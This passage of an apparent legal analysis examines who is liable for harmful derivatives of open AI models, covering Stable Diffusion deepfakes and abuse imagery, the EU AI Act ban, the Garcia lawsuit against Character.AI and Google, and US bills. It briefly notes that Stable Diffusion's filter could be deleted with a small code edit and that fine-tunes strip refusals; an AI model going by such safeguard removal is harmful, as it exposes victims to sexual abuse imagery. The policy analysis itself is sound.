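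The Srebrenica judgment only partly supports the reply. The Court did not have to decide how much effort would have been enough, because Serbia had shown none. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on a developer that filtered its data but ran no fine-tuning tests, or ran good tests and then released the model despite a worrying result. Genocide is also so grave that almost any lawful effort to stop it is reasonable, whereas withholding a useful model to prevent a few cases of fraud is much harder to justify.

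What counts as "reasonable" must therefore depend on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and how burdensome the precaution would be. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could plausibly say that it had tested for the most serious harms and found the added risk small. If the altered model had reached the High level, releasing gpt-oss unchanged would have been hard to defend, but the company could still have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge or limited access to vetted users. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues, and that safe releases will then need new methods.

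Developers often add that a release does little harm if equally capable models are already public. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This is a fair point when weighing harms and benefits, but it cannot be a complete defence, because five companies could then each publish a dangerous model, point to the other four, and none would be responsible. Wallace and colleagues see the same danger in a series of releases that each add only a little risk, and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

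Smaller developers worry most about the cost of precautions. A university group cannot spend a million dollars attacking its own model. But the Court made the duty depend on each state's capacity, so a similar duty for developers would require less of a small group, whose model will usually be less dangerous too. The group could still use a published filter, say clearly what it had not tested, and release the model in stages. Such a duty would make some releases slower and more expensive, and would stop a few altogether. It would end open release only if courts treated every harmful derivative as proof that the developer had not tried hard enough.

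## Stable Diffusion and the derivatives used for sexual abuse imagery

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that makes images from written descriptions. Since its release in August 2022, people have used it and its derivatives to make sexual images of real adults and of children. Most of those who fine-tuned it were strangers to its developers (arrangement 1). The tests in the earlier sections assume a single original developer, but Stable Diffusion had several, and they argued over one of the releases.

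### Who made Stable Diffusion

The method behind Stable Diffusion came from a university group, which published it in December 2021 in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Robin Rombach was at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, and one of his four co-authors, Patrick Esser, worked for Runway, a company that makes video-editing software. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. The paper's model does this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computing and later allowed people to run Stable Diffusion at home.

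Stability AI, a London start-up, then paid for the computing to train a larger version, and Rombach and Esser led the work. The training images came from LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, which the German non-profit LAION had compiled.

Stability AI released the Stable Diffusion weights to researchers on August 10, 2022 and to the public on August 22. TechCrunch reported that week that a copy had already leaked to 4chan, where users were making nude pictures of celebrities.

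### What the developers knew and changed at each release

The first public version, 1.4, came with a model card, a document describing how a model was made and its intended use. The card warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was unfit for use in products without further safety measures. It also listed impersonating people without their consent as misuse, and the licence prohibited using the model to harm minors. The accompanying software blacked out pictures that it classified as sexual, but anyone running the model on their own computer could remove this filter with a small change to the code.

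The developers therefore knew of the general danger and relied mainly on safeguards that a user could delete. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, told The Verge in September 2022 that users were responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and that harmful uses would be a very small share of the total. No public evidence shows the developers knew then that the training data included images of child abuse.

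In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, complained to the White House that people were using Stable Diffusion to make pornography, some of it depicting real people. Stability AI held back version 1.5, and its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, said this was because regulators and the public wanted stronger steps against illegal uses. Runway published version 1.5 anyway on October 20. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Runway replied that it had created the model with the Munich researchers, and thanked Stability AI for providing the computing power. Stability AI soon withdrew its request.

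Runway decided to publish version 1.5. Under the effective control test, Stability AI's financial support doesn't make that decision Stability AI's. But Runway's role does little to excuse Stability AI's wider record, because Stability AI had published version 1.4 two months earlier, with much the same training and the same weaknesses.

Stability AI changed the training data for version 2.0, released on November 24, 2022. LAION's classifier estimates the probability that a picture is sexually explicit, and Stability AI discarded pictures that scored above 0.1. Users complained that the new model drew people badly. On December 7 the company released version 2.1. It had raised the threshold to 0.98 for the last stage of training, which excluded only pictures the classifier rated as almost certainly explicit. Stability AI said the version 2.0 filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of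 people.

That was a real drawback, and a developer may reasonably adjust a filter that discards holiday photographs. Still, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0 within about three months of the first release, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could have done so in August. The later filter did not change the weights already released, and many modifiers kept using version 1.5.

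Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, saying it was retiring research models it no longer maintained. Other copies remained online.

### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Thiel could not lawfully collect and view the suspected images, so he used LAION's own scores to pick out the links most likely to lead to explicit pictures. He then submitted these to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He also searched for pictures closely resembling the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results.

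Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in every 1.8 million in the dataset, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number is probably higher, because many links were dead by then and fingerprint matching mainly detects images that someone has already reported.

The finding does not show that these images gave Stable Diffusion its ability to depict abuse, and Thiel did not claim that it did. A model that has learned from lawful pornography and from ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. A developer would therefore need to remove every known abuse image and also avoid training the same model on both explicit material and pictures of children. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

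LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. Stability AI told reporters that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset and that it had not released version 1.5. Thiel's study changed what a developer should have known. A developer that trained on the uncleaned list in 2024 could no longer say, as one could in 2022, that nobody had told it about abuse images in LAION-5B. Even in 2022, though, a developer could have run a similar check itself.

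### How many derivatives there are

The best count of derivatives comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study by Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute. The study analysed the descriptions and download figures of models on public sites, chiefly Civitai, a marketplace for image models. It found nearly 35,000 variants made to imitate an identifiable person, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the variants. Some targets were international celebrities, and others had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

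Many of these variants are LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptations. A LoRA is a small file of adjustments that a user loads on top of a base model, so its maker doesn't have to distribute the whole model. Hawkins and colleagues report that making one can take as few as 20 pictures of the person depicted, 15 minutes and a good home computer. The base models they studied included Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model from the German company Black Forest Labs.

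The download figures do not show how many images people made or how many people downloaded the models, since one person may download many files. A model of an actress's face can also make harmless pictures, although the researchers found that many descriptions signalled an intention to make sexual ones. The count also leaves out models that people share privately.

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, examined a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts selected the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 of them broke British law. The foundation reported that offenders favoured open models they could run on their own machines. In 2024 it described fine-tuned models that offenders had made to produce new images of known victims. For 2025 it reported 3,440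 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 the year before, and classed about two thirds of them in the most severe legal category.

The foundation's totals are not broken down by model. The 2023 images are reasonable evidence of how offenders used Stable Diffusion and similar models, but the 2025 videos are much weaker evidence because Stable Diffusion makes still pictures and offenders now have many other models available.

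### What the base model, the modifier and the site each add

The original developers gave Stable Diffusion its general ability to draw realistic bodies, and the sexual material in its early training data made nude ones easier to produce. The training data also included enough pictures of famous people for the model to imitate some of them. If someone typed a celebrity's name into version 1.4 with the filter off and got a nude picture, the complaint concerns the original model, because nobody had fine-tuned it.

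A student with 300 followers probably does not appear in the base model's training data. A modifier who trains a LoRA, a small add-on file, on her photographs supplies her likeness, which turns a picture of an invented woman into an attack on a real one. Other modifiers make files that improve the model's depiction of sexual acts without depicting any particular person. A user can load both files together, so the user and two modifiers may all contribute to one image without ever having met. Comparing the image with what the base model produces alone would help show how much the original model contributed.

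Under the effective control test, creating a LoRA is the modifier's own act, and generating an image with it is the user's. That seems right for Stable Diffusion, because there is no sign that Stability AI or Runway commissioned a sexual derivative. The stronger accusation against them is that they published a model with sexual content in it and a filter that almost anyone could easily remove.

A hosting site contributes by letting people find the derivative, and some sites do more. Kang and colleagues note that users can combine two models on Civitai without their own equipment, in which case Civitai's computers do the modifying. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models they wanted. By analogy, the fine-tuning could be attributed to a user who offered a reward for a model of a named person, but not to Civitai merely for running the reward system. In May 2025, under pressure from payment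 companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, which it could have done at any time in the previous two and a half years.

Hugging Face hosts about three million models, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). It also hosts Spaces, pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the nine most popular image-editing tools there. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). Stan adds that only 3% had any moderation, a figure that must refer to a larger group than the nine. Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom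 and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content.

A site that runs such a tool on its own pages can stop it within minutes, so its position is closer to that of a company hosting fine-tuning than to Stability AI's. After a report like this one, the site also knows which tools to check. If it has a duty to prevent the harm, it has little excuse for leaving them online.

Removing models from the large sites will not reach those shared elsewhere. Of the 19 model makers Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 shared models on private servers of the chat service Discord. They were making things like anime characters and hairstyles, not abuse images, but someone with worse intentions can share models the same way.

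### The EU ban of December 2026

Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, has banned certain AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers video and audio as well as pictures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Digital Omnibus, added it. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Grok had drawn the most public attention to the problem. Grok is the chatbot built into the social network X, and users made countless such images with it early in 2026.

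The ban applies to the provider of a system intended to make the prohibited material, such as an undressing app. It also applies to the provider of a system with some other purpose if the system's design, training or abilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban can therefore cover a general image generator even if its maker never wanted anyone to use it that way.

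The regulation's explanatory recitals list examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also plan for foreseeable attempts to get round them and correct misuse that it observes or learns about. If a provider keeps "effective control" of a system, such as through a website, it may have to track and report misuse. The regulation uses this phrase to mean power over the system, which differs from the International Court of Justice's usage.

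Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system, break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, says the ban covers private individuals. That is doubtful for purely personal use, because Article 2(10) of the Act exempts individuals from deployers' obligations in "a purely personal non-professional activity". Criminal law may still apply to them.

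Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk at most €700,000. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

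### Whether the ban covers the maker of a general image model

If a company released Stable Diffusion 1.4 in Europe today, with its software and removable filter, sexual images of real people would be a foreseeable result, since the model card mentioned the adult material in the training data. Users could also produce such images reliably. The filter would probably not count as an adequate safeguard, because under the recitals providers should anticipate circumvention that needs no "significant technical modification", and deleting a filter with a small edit hardly seems significant. The company would have to do more, such as cleaning the training data, as Stability AI did for version 2.0.

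The answer is less certain if the company publishes only the weights. The ban refers to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's scope clause still lists systems and general-purpose models separately. Alexandersson therefore doubts that the ban covers distributing weights alone in the same way as offering a finished system.

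There are good arguments for and against applying the ban to models. A ban with such high fines should not be stretched beyond its wording, and the legislators could have written "models" if they had meant them. But the recitals mention open-source releases, and two of the safeguards they list, data cleaning and refusal training, have to be built into the model. It would also be odd if a company could avoid the ban by leaving out a simple interface that any hobbyist can add. Free release is not a defence in itself, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, as Osborne Clarke shows in an earlier mark-up of the text.

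According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as their own new system. The new paragraphs of Article 5 do not state this expressly, but they support the same conclusion. They cover a modifier who offers an undressing system because of that system's intended purpose, and they hold the original provider responsible only for what its system does without significant technical modification.

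The law does not define "significant". If it refers to effort, training a LoRA for 15 minutes may not qualify, and the original developer would have to guard against the most predictable LoRAs. If it refers to how much the model's behaviour changes, a LoRA that teaches it a new face or a new sexual act probably qualifies, and the modifier alone would be responsible. The second reading seems better for likenesses of private people, since the original developer cannot remove a face that its model has never learned. The first makes more sense for a derivative that merely restores a capability the developer had only superficially suppressed.

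AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin-based civil society group, argued during the negotiations that the ban should cover only systems without adequate safeguards and should not endanger open-source development. The final text largely follows that approach for general systems. The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, so the meaning of "significant" may soon become clearer.

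The rule for general systems is structured more like the duty to prevent in the Srebrenica judgment than like any test of attribution, because it depends on what the provider could foresee and what the provider did about it. The rule is stricter than that duty in one respect, because an EU authority can act against an unsafe image generator before anyone has used it to harm a particular person.

### Legal action so far

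Nobody seems to have sued or fined Stability AI, Runway or the Munich researchers over a sexual derivative that someone else made. Getty Images did sue Stability AI in London, but over the use of its photographs in training and the appearance of its watermarks in generated pictures, and lost most of the case in November 2025.

Authorities have instead pursued users, website operators and online platforms. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. That August the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing websites. On the day the EU ban took effect, the Commission's first step was to use its powers under a separate law on online platforms to send questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about the spread of undressing apps.

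New criminal law may keep the focus on people who modify models. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill to criminalise AI models "optimised to create child sexual abuse material". That wording fits someone who fine-tunes a model for that purpose, but would not normally fit the developer of a general model.

A victim who wanted to sue an original developer would first have to show which model produced the image. This could be difficult because the maker of the image may be anonymous and the files may be gone. If the image came from a derivative of version 1.5, Stability AI would reply that Runway published that version. Runway could answer that version 1.4 was already public and would have worked just as well for the modifier. The victim's best claim would probably concern the decision to publish, citing the developers' own model card and how soon Stability AI filtered the data for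 version 2.0.

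## Google and Character.AI: suing the company behind another company's chatbot

No American court seems to have decided whether a developer must pay for harm done by someone else's fine-tuned version of its model. The closest ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Google go ahead over a chatbot built by another company, Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to AI characters. The ruling shows which claims a supplier may have to face, but the parties agreed to settle before trial, so the court never decided whether Google was responsible.

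### The death and the lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a boy from Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He became withdrawn, and his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024, aged 14, moments after his last exchange with that character.

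His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) named Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google as defendants. She claimed negligence and strict product liability, which requires a defective product but no proof of carelessness. She alleged that the defendants had designed the characters to seem human and offered them to children without adequate safeguards. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Character Technologies replied that she had quoted the chats selectively and that the character had explicitly discouraged Sewell from suicide.

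### What Google supplied

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to Garcia, Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged the two engineers to stay and keep developing the technology. They left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies, and launched their chatbot in September 2022. Garcia alleged that everyone involved understood they were leaving to get around Google's rules. She called the start-up a vehicle for dangerous technology over which Google would eventually gain "effective control". The International Court of Justice uses the same phrase, probably by coincidence, since Garcia was describing where the technology ended up and not who directed a particular act.

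In May 2023 Character Technologies began using Google Cloud, which gave it the specialised chips it needed to run its model. Google also held a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Garcia alleged that the product could not have existed without Google's chips.

On August 2, 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google. Google rehired both founders and, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, took on 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees, all from a research team. Character Technologies also licensed its language model to Google. Because Google received this licence rather than granting it, and did so five months after Sewell's death, the licence is not evidence that Google supplied the chatbot he used. It also doesn't look like adoption of the chatbot's earlier conduct, because paying to use a model is different from accepting responsibility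 for what it has done.

José Castañeda, a Google spokesman, told Bloomberg that the companies were "completely separate" and that Google had never helped design or manage Character.AI's technology. But Google reportedly warned the start-up in early 2024 that it might remove the app from its Play Store over the safety of teenagers, and the start-up then strengthened its filters. If so, Google had some influence over the app's safety. However, an app store can refuse to carry a product it didn't design, so the warning is better evidence of what Google knew and could have demanded than of control over the chatbot.

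### Whether Character.AI's model was a derivative of Google's

On the public evidence, Character.AI's model was not a derivative of Google's LaMDA. A derivative starts from another developer's weights, and nobody has publicly shown that LaMDA's weights ever left Google. Character Technologies said that it trained its own model. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence with Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023), an interview by a16z, an investor in the company, Shazeer said the computing cost about $2 million.

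Garcia alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". If she meant the weights, and was right, Character.AI's model was a derivative of Google's. But she may have meant that two engineers took their knowledge and methods to a new company and built a new model there, similar to LaMDA. Google's alleged role is therefore closest to that of a developer with a supported partner (arrangement 4), except that the partner may never have received a model.

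Character Technologies later began modifying other companies' models. After the 2024 deal, it planned to stop building its own models and use open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Its next chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it relied more than ever on Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek, Futurism reported. Because those chatbots would be built on another company's weights, a lawsuit over one of them could raise a question that Garcia's did not, which is whether a developer is responsible for harm done by someone else's modified version of its model.

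### Suing Google without proving that it ran Character.AI

In March 2025 Sheila Leunig, a lawyer who advises AI start-ups, predicted that Garcia would have to show that Google was running Character.AI and had made the business decisions that led to the death. That would be a demanding test, close to effective control, and it would make sense if Garcia wanted the court to treat the start-up's conduct as Google's own.

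American law sometimes treats a company and its owners as one. In Florida, a claimant must show that the owners dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. The first requirement resembles the International Court's complete dependence test. Garcia used this argument against the two founders, who said a Florida court had no power over them, and the judge gave her time to look for evidence.

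The plaintiff brought two claims against Google that can succeed even if Google and Character.AI are entirely separate companies. A supplier can be liable for a part it provided, or for knowingly helping with another company's wrong. Judge Anne Conway allowed both claims to proceed in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025).

### Google as the maker of a component

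Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a part is liable for harm done by the finished product in two situations. In one, the part itself was defective and caused the harm. In the other, the maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. If liability were broader, a company that sells defect-free bolts would have to check the design of every machine its customers build.

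Conway first said that Google had supplied no component if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology like LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She cited a case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name drug's label. The brand-name companies had not supplied a component just because a competitor chose to use the same words.

But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the chatbot's design, and Conway accepted this as enough to allege that Google supplied a component. She relied on Google's supply of computing to find it adequately alleged that the company took part in integrating the component. Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its humanlike manner led Sewell to read too much into its words. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company had not created or designed "any component part"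 of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the decision historic.

The reasoning about computing seems weak. Renting out the chips that run a model does not show that their owner helped to design the chatbot. Conway herself contrasted the case with one in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court still found that the supplier had not substantially participated in integrating them. Her argument also depends heavily on the allegation that Character.AI would not have existed without Google's chips. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar inference about the contras, and even the overall control test requires help with planning as well as support.

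However, a component supplier is responsible for less than it would be under overall control, because it is liable only for harm that results from its defective part or from the defective integration. If Character Technologies had also sold its users' bank details, Google would not have been responsible for that merely because it had supplied a component.

Conway's limit on public technology would probably not protect every developer of an open model. Someone who reads a research paper and trains a similar model has copied an idea, much as the generic drug makers copied a label. But if a company downloads Llama and builds a product on it, the product contains Meta's own weights, which look far more like a component.

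If Meta had no role in the integration, the claimant would still have to prove that the weights were defective when Meta released them. A defect at release is plausible if the unmodified model encourages self-harm in the same conversations, and less plausible if the model becomes dangerous only after a modifier trains it on thousands of abusive chats. A model whose refusals almost anyone can remove falls between these cases. A claimant could call this weakness a design defect, and the developer could answer that no open model has a safeguard that can withstand every modifier.

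Participation matters more for a partner that the developer supports. If the developer's engineers choose the training data and decide how the model will behave in the partner's product, they are helping to integrate the model into that product. That would be much better evidence of participation than a contract for cloud computing.

### Google as a knowing helper

To claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, Garcia had to allege that the start-up committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. Proof that a company should have known is not enough. Courts have often made this distinction in cases about banks. A bank does not know of a customer's fraud merely because it ignored odd transactions on the account. But in one case against Wells Fargo, the claimant alleged that the bank's own investigator had examined a fraudster's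 accounts and found unusual activity, and the court accepted that this supported an inference that the bank knew.

Conway thought Garcia had alleged more than that Google ignored warning signs, because Google's employees had studied the dangers that its models posed to users. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character Technologies had done about those dangers afterwards. If Google believed that someone had fixed the problem, it did not know that the start-up was distributing a defective product. The research also concerned LaMDA, so it does not by itself show that Google knew another company was selling a different model with the same flaw.

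The leading authority on substantial assistance is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2023. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The companies knew in general that the group's supporters used the platforms, and their algorithms recommended its posts to people likely to be interested. The justices held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack, because the group had used services open to everyone on the same terms and nothing suggested that the companies had deliberately taken part.

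Conway distinguished Google's help to Character Technologies because, according to Garcia, Google had offered its services only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to the start-up's needs. Conway also considered how much Google helped, for how long, and how close the two companies were.

These factors come from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who kept the accounts for her partner's burglary business. He killed a man during one of the burglaries. The court held her liable for the death even though she had not known he would kill anyone, because she knew she was helping an unlawful business and violence was a foreseeable result. The International Court of Justice applied a stricter test in the Srebrenica case, requiring proof that Serbia had known of the particular crime while it was supplying the army.

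For the stranger and the licensee (arrangements 1 and 2), *Taamneh* strongly favours the developer, because the developer publishes the same file for everyone. The case probably also protects a host that sells a standard fine-tuning service and knows only that some customers will misuse it. The supported partner is different because the developer tailors its help to one project, but a claimant should still have to show that the developer knew about the wrong.

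If a host keeps serving a customer after learning of a fraud, the American rule may be more lenient towards it than Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Under the text of Article 16, knowing and significant help is enough, even if other customers get the same service. An American court might still consider an ordinary service, on ordinary terms, too passive to make the host liable. The host's position would be much worse if it had made a special exception to keep the customer.

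The requirement to prove knowledge is also hard to meet. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) identifies requirements of this kind, and the difficulty of obtaining evidence, as major obstacles to holding developers responsible under American law. Garcia had an unusual advantage because newspapers had already reported on Google's internal arguments about LaMDA.

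### Foreseeable harm and the wrongs of others

Negligence does not require actual knowledge of another company's wrong, so it is closer to the duty to prevent than to aid or assistance. In Florida, a person whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who is in a position to control that risk, owes them a duty of care. Conway held that Garcia had alleged both conditions, since the defendants had released Character.AI to the public while aware of its dangers.

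She did not accept Garcia's other argument, that the company's control over the app created a special duty to prevent suicide. A hospital can owe such a duty to a patient it confines because it can supervise and restrain that patient, but controlling a chatbot does not give a company that power over the person using it.

This part of the ruling offers little guidance about suppliers, because Conway discussed the defendants together and did not explain how Google had released another company's app. The requirement of control does not necessarily protect developers of open weights, because Conway tied the duty to the release, when developers still control the weights.

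A careless defendant may escape liability if someone else's later act was the real cause of the harm. American lawyers call such an act an intervening or superseding cause, and whether it excuses the defendant usually depends on whether it was foreseeable. A crime nobody could have expected normally does excuse the defendant, but a crime does not if the risk of it is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that hands room keys to anyone who asks is at least partly responsible when a thief uses one to rob a guest.

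A developer's liability for a derivative depends in large part on how predictable the modification was. The developer can hardly claim that it didn't expect anyone to remove the model's refusals. It has a better argument if the modifier used rare data and months of specialised training to add an ability the original lacked. The modifier remains liable in either case, and the court may divide the damages between them.

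Unlike the law of attribution, negligence law starts from causation, then limits liability through duty, foreseeability and intervening causes. A developer can therefore be liable in negligence for contributing to harm even if someone else did all the modifying. Conway did not decide whether Character Technologies' own design choices broke the causal link between Google and Sewell's death.

### What the ruling left open, and how the case ended

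Google had asked Conway to dismiss the claims before either side presented its evidence. At that stage an American judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they support a plausible claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether Google had supplied a component, whether it knew of a defect, or whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Google could have contested all three points later. Her decision also does not bind other courts, because she is a trial judge.

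Judge Conway said that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. Some accounts overstate this. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, says she concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for protected speech. If a higher court gave the output constitutional protection, many claims against model developers could become much harder to win.

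Garcia amended her complaint in July 2025, adding detail on how Google had allegedly helped, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). On January 7, 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle her case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the settlements still needed final terms and court approval. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

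The timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still describes the settlement as pending in late February, when a law firm was claiming a share of the fees. There is no sign that anyone has reopened the case. The settlement shows that a supplier may end up negotiating with victims long before a court decides whether it did anything wrong. It is not a finding of fault, and companies often settle to avoid cost and publicity.

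### Whether giving a model away should matter

Google was dealing with a business partner, but many original developers give their weights away. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that free release should not give them immunity. Developers may feel that someone who receives a free model has little right to complain about it, and that a stranger injured by a derivative has even less. Choi compares the assumption that free release brings immunity to charitable immunity, an old rule that protected hospitals and other charities from lawsuits by people they had injured, and that American courts largely abandoned during the twentieth century. A patient carelessly injured by a charity hospital still bears the loss, even if the hospital does a great deal of good.

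The comparison is convincing up to a point. A company's generosity to its users is a poor reason to make someone else bear the loss, especially someone who never used the model. But a developer without immunity is not automatically liable. The claimant must still prove a duty, a failure to take reasonable care, and a link between that failure and the injury. A court can also consider the public benefits of open release when it decides which precautions were reasonable, though those benefits can't excuse a developer that took none.

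### Product liability or negligence

Garcia wanted strict liability because she would then not have to prove carelessness. Conway allowed that claim only where it concerned the app's design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, not the ideas expressed in the chats. This distinction fits an app maker better than a base model developer, because age checks are the app maker's job and a base model's main product is text.

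Strict liability also has critics. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh all its consequences, and that it could discourage the development of AI systems whose benefits outweigh their harms. This objection is strongest for general-purpose models, because a developer might have to pay damages for every fraud committed with its model while earning nothing from the medical research that the model makes easier.

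Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. The article also lists open release among the areas where product liability has limited reach. But Ramakrishnan would extend negligence so that a claimant could go before a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it.

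That proposal makes sense when a developer's own model misbehaves unexpectedly. It would be harder to justify for a version that someone else deliberately trained to defraud people, because that model would be doing what the modifier intended. A court would first need to know whether the original model already had the dangerous behaviour.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and therefore wants regulation before harm occurs. In Garcia's case, for example, Google's research into the dangers of LaMDA became her best evidence that the company knew of a defect. A company that had never researched those dangers would have been harder to sue for knowing assistance. Negligence claims reduce this problem, because a court can treat the failure to investigate as careless in itself, but they do not remove it.

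### Proposals in Congress

In September 2025 Garcia asked a Senate subcommittee to protect state product liability law so that people could sue companies and investors that knowingly design harmful AI. In her written statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she also asked for age checks, safety tests and crisis procedures. Later that month the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, and its senior Democrat, Dick Durbin, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law for harm caused by defects.

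The bill also covers deployers, the companies that use or operate AI systems. A deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as if it were the developer, so a company that turned a general model into a dangerous chatbot could not defend itself by saying that someone else had trained it. But making the modifier liable does not in itself release the original developer. If the model was already defective, both might have to pay. As under the EU ban, courts would also have to decide whether to judge if a modification is substantial by the effort it took or by its effect on the model.

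In autumn 2026 several senators from both parties went further and called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Misuse is closer to the problem of harmful derivatives than Garcia's claims were, since she complained that a chatbot's own maker had designed it badly. It may be fair to make a developer compensate victims for a careless release, but criminally punishing it for a stranger's crime is much harder to defend unless it knew what the stranger planned to do.

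## The EU AI Act and California's SB 1047: dividing duties by the size of the modification

Lawmakers who want to prevent harm from AI models must decide who has to test and document a modified model. The EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, both base the answer partly on how much computing the modification took. They differ most when that amount is small, as it nearly always is. In the EU, someone whose modification falls below the threshold has none of the duties of a model's provider. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take care over the modified version too.

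### Modified systems and modified models

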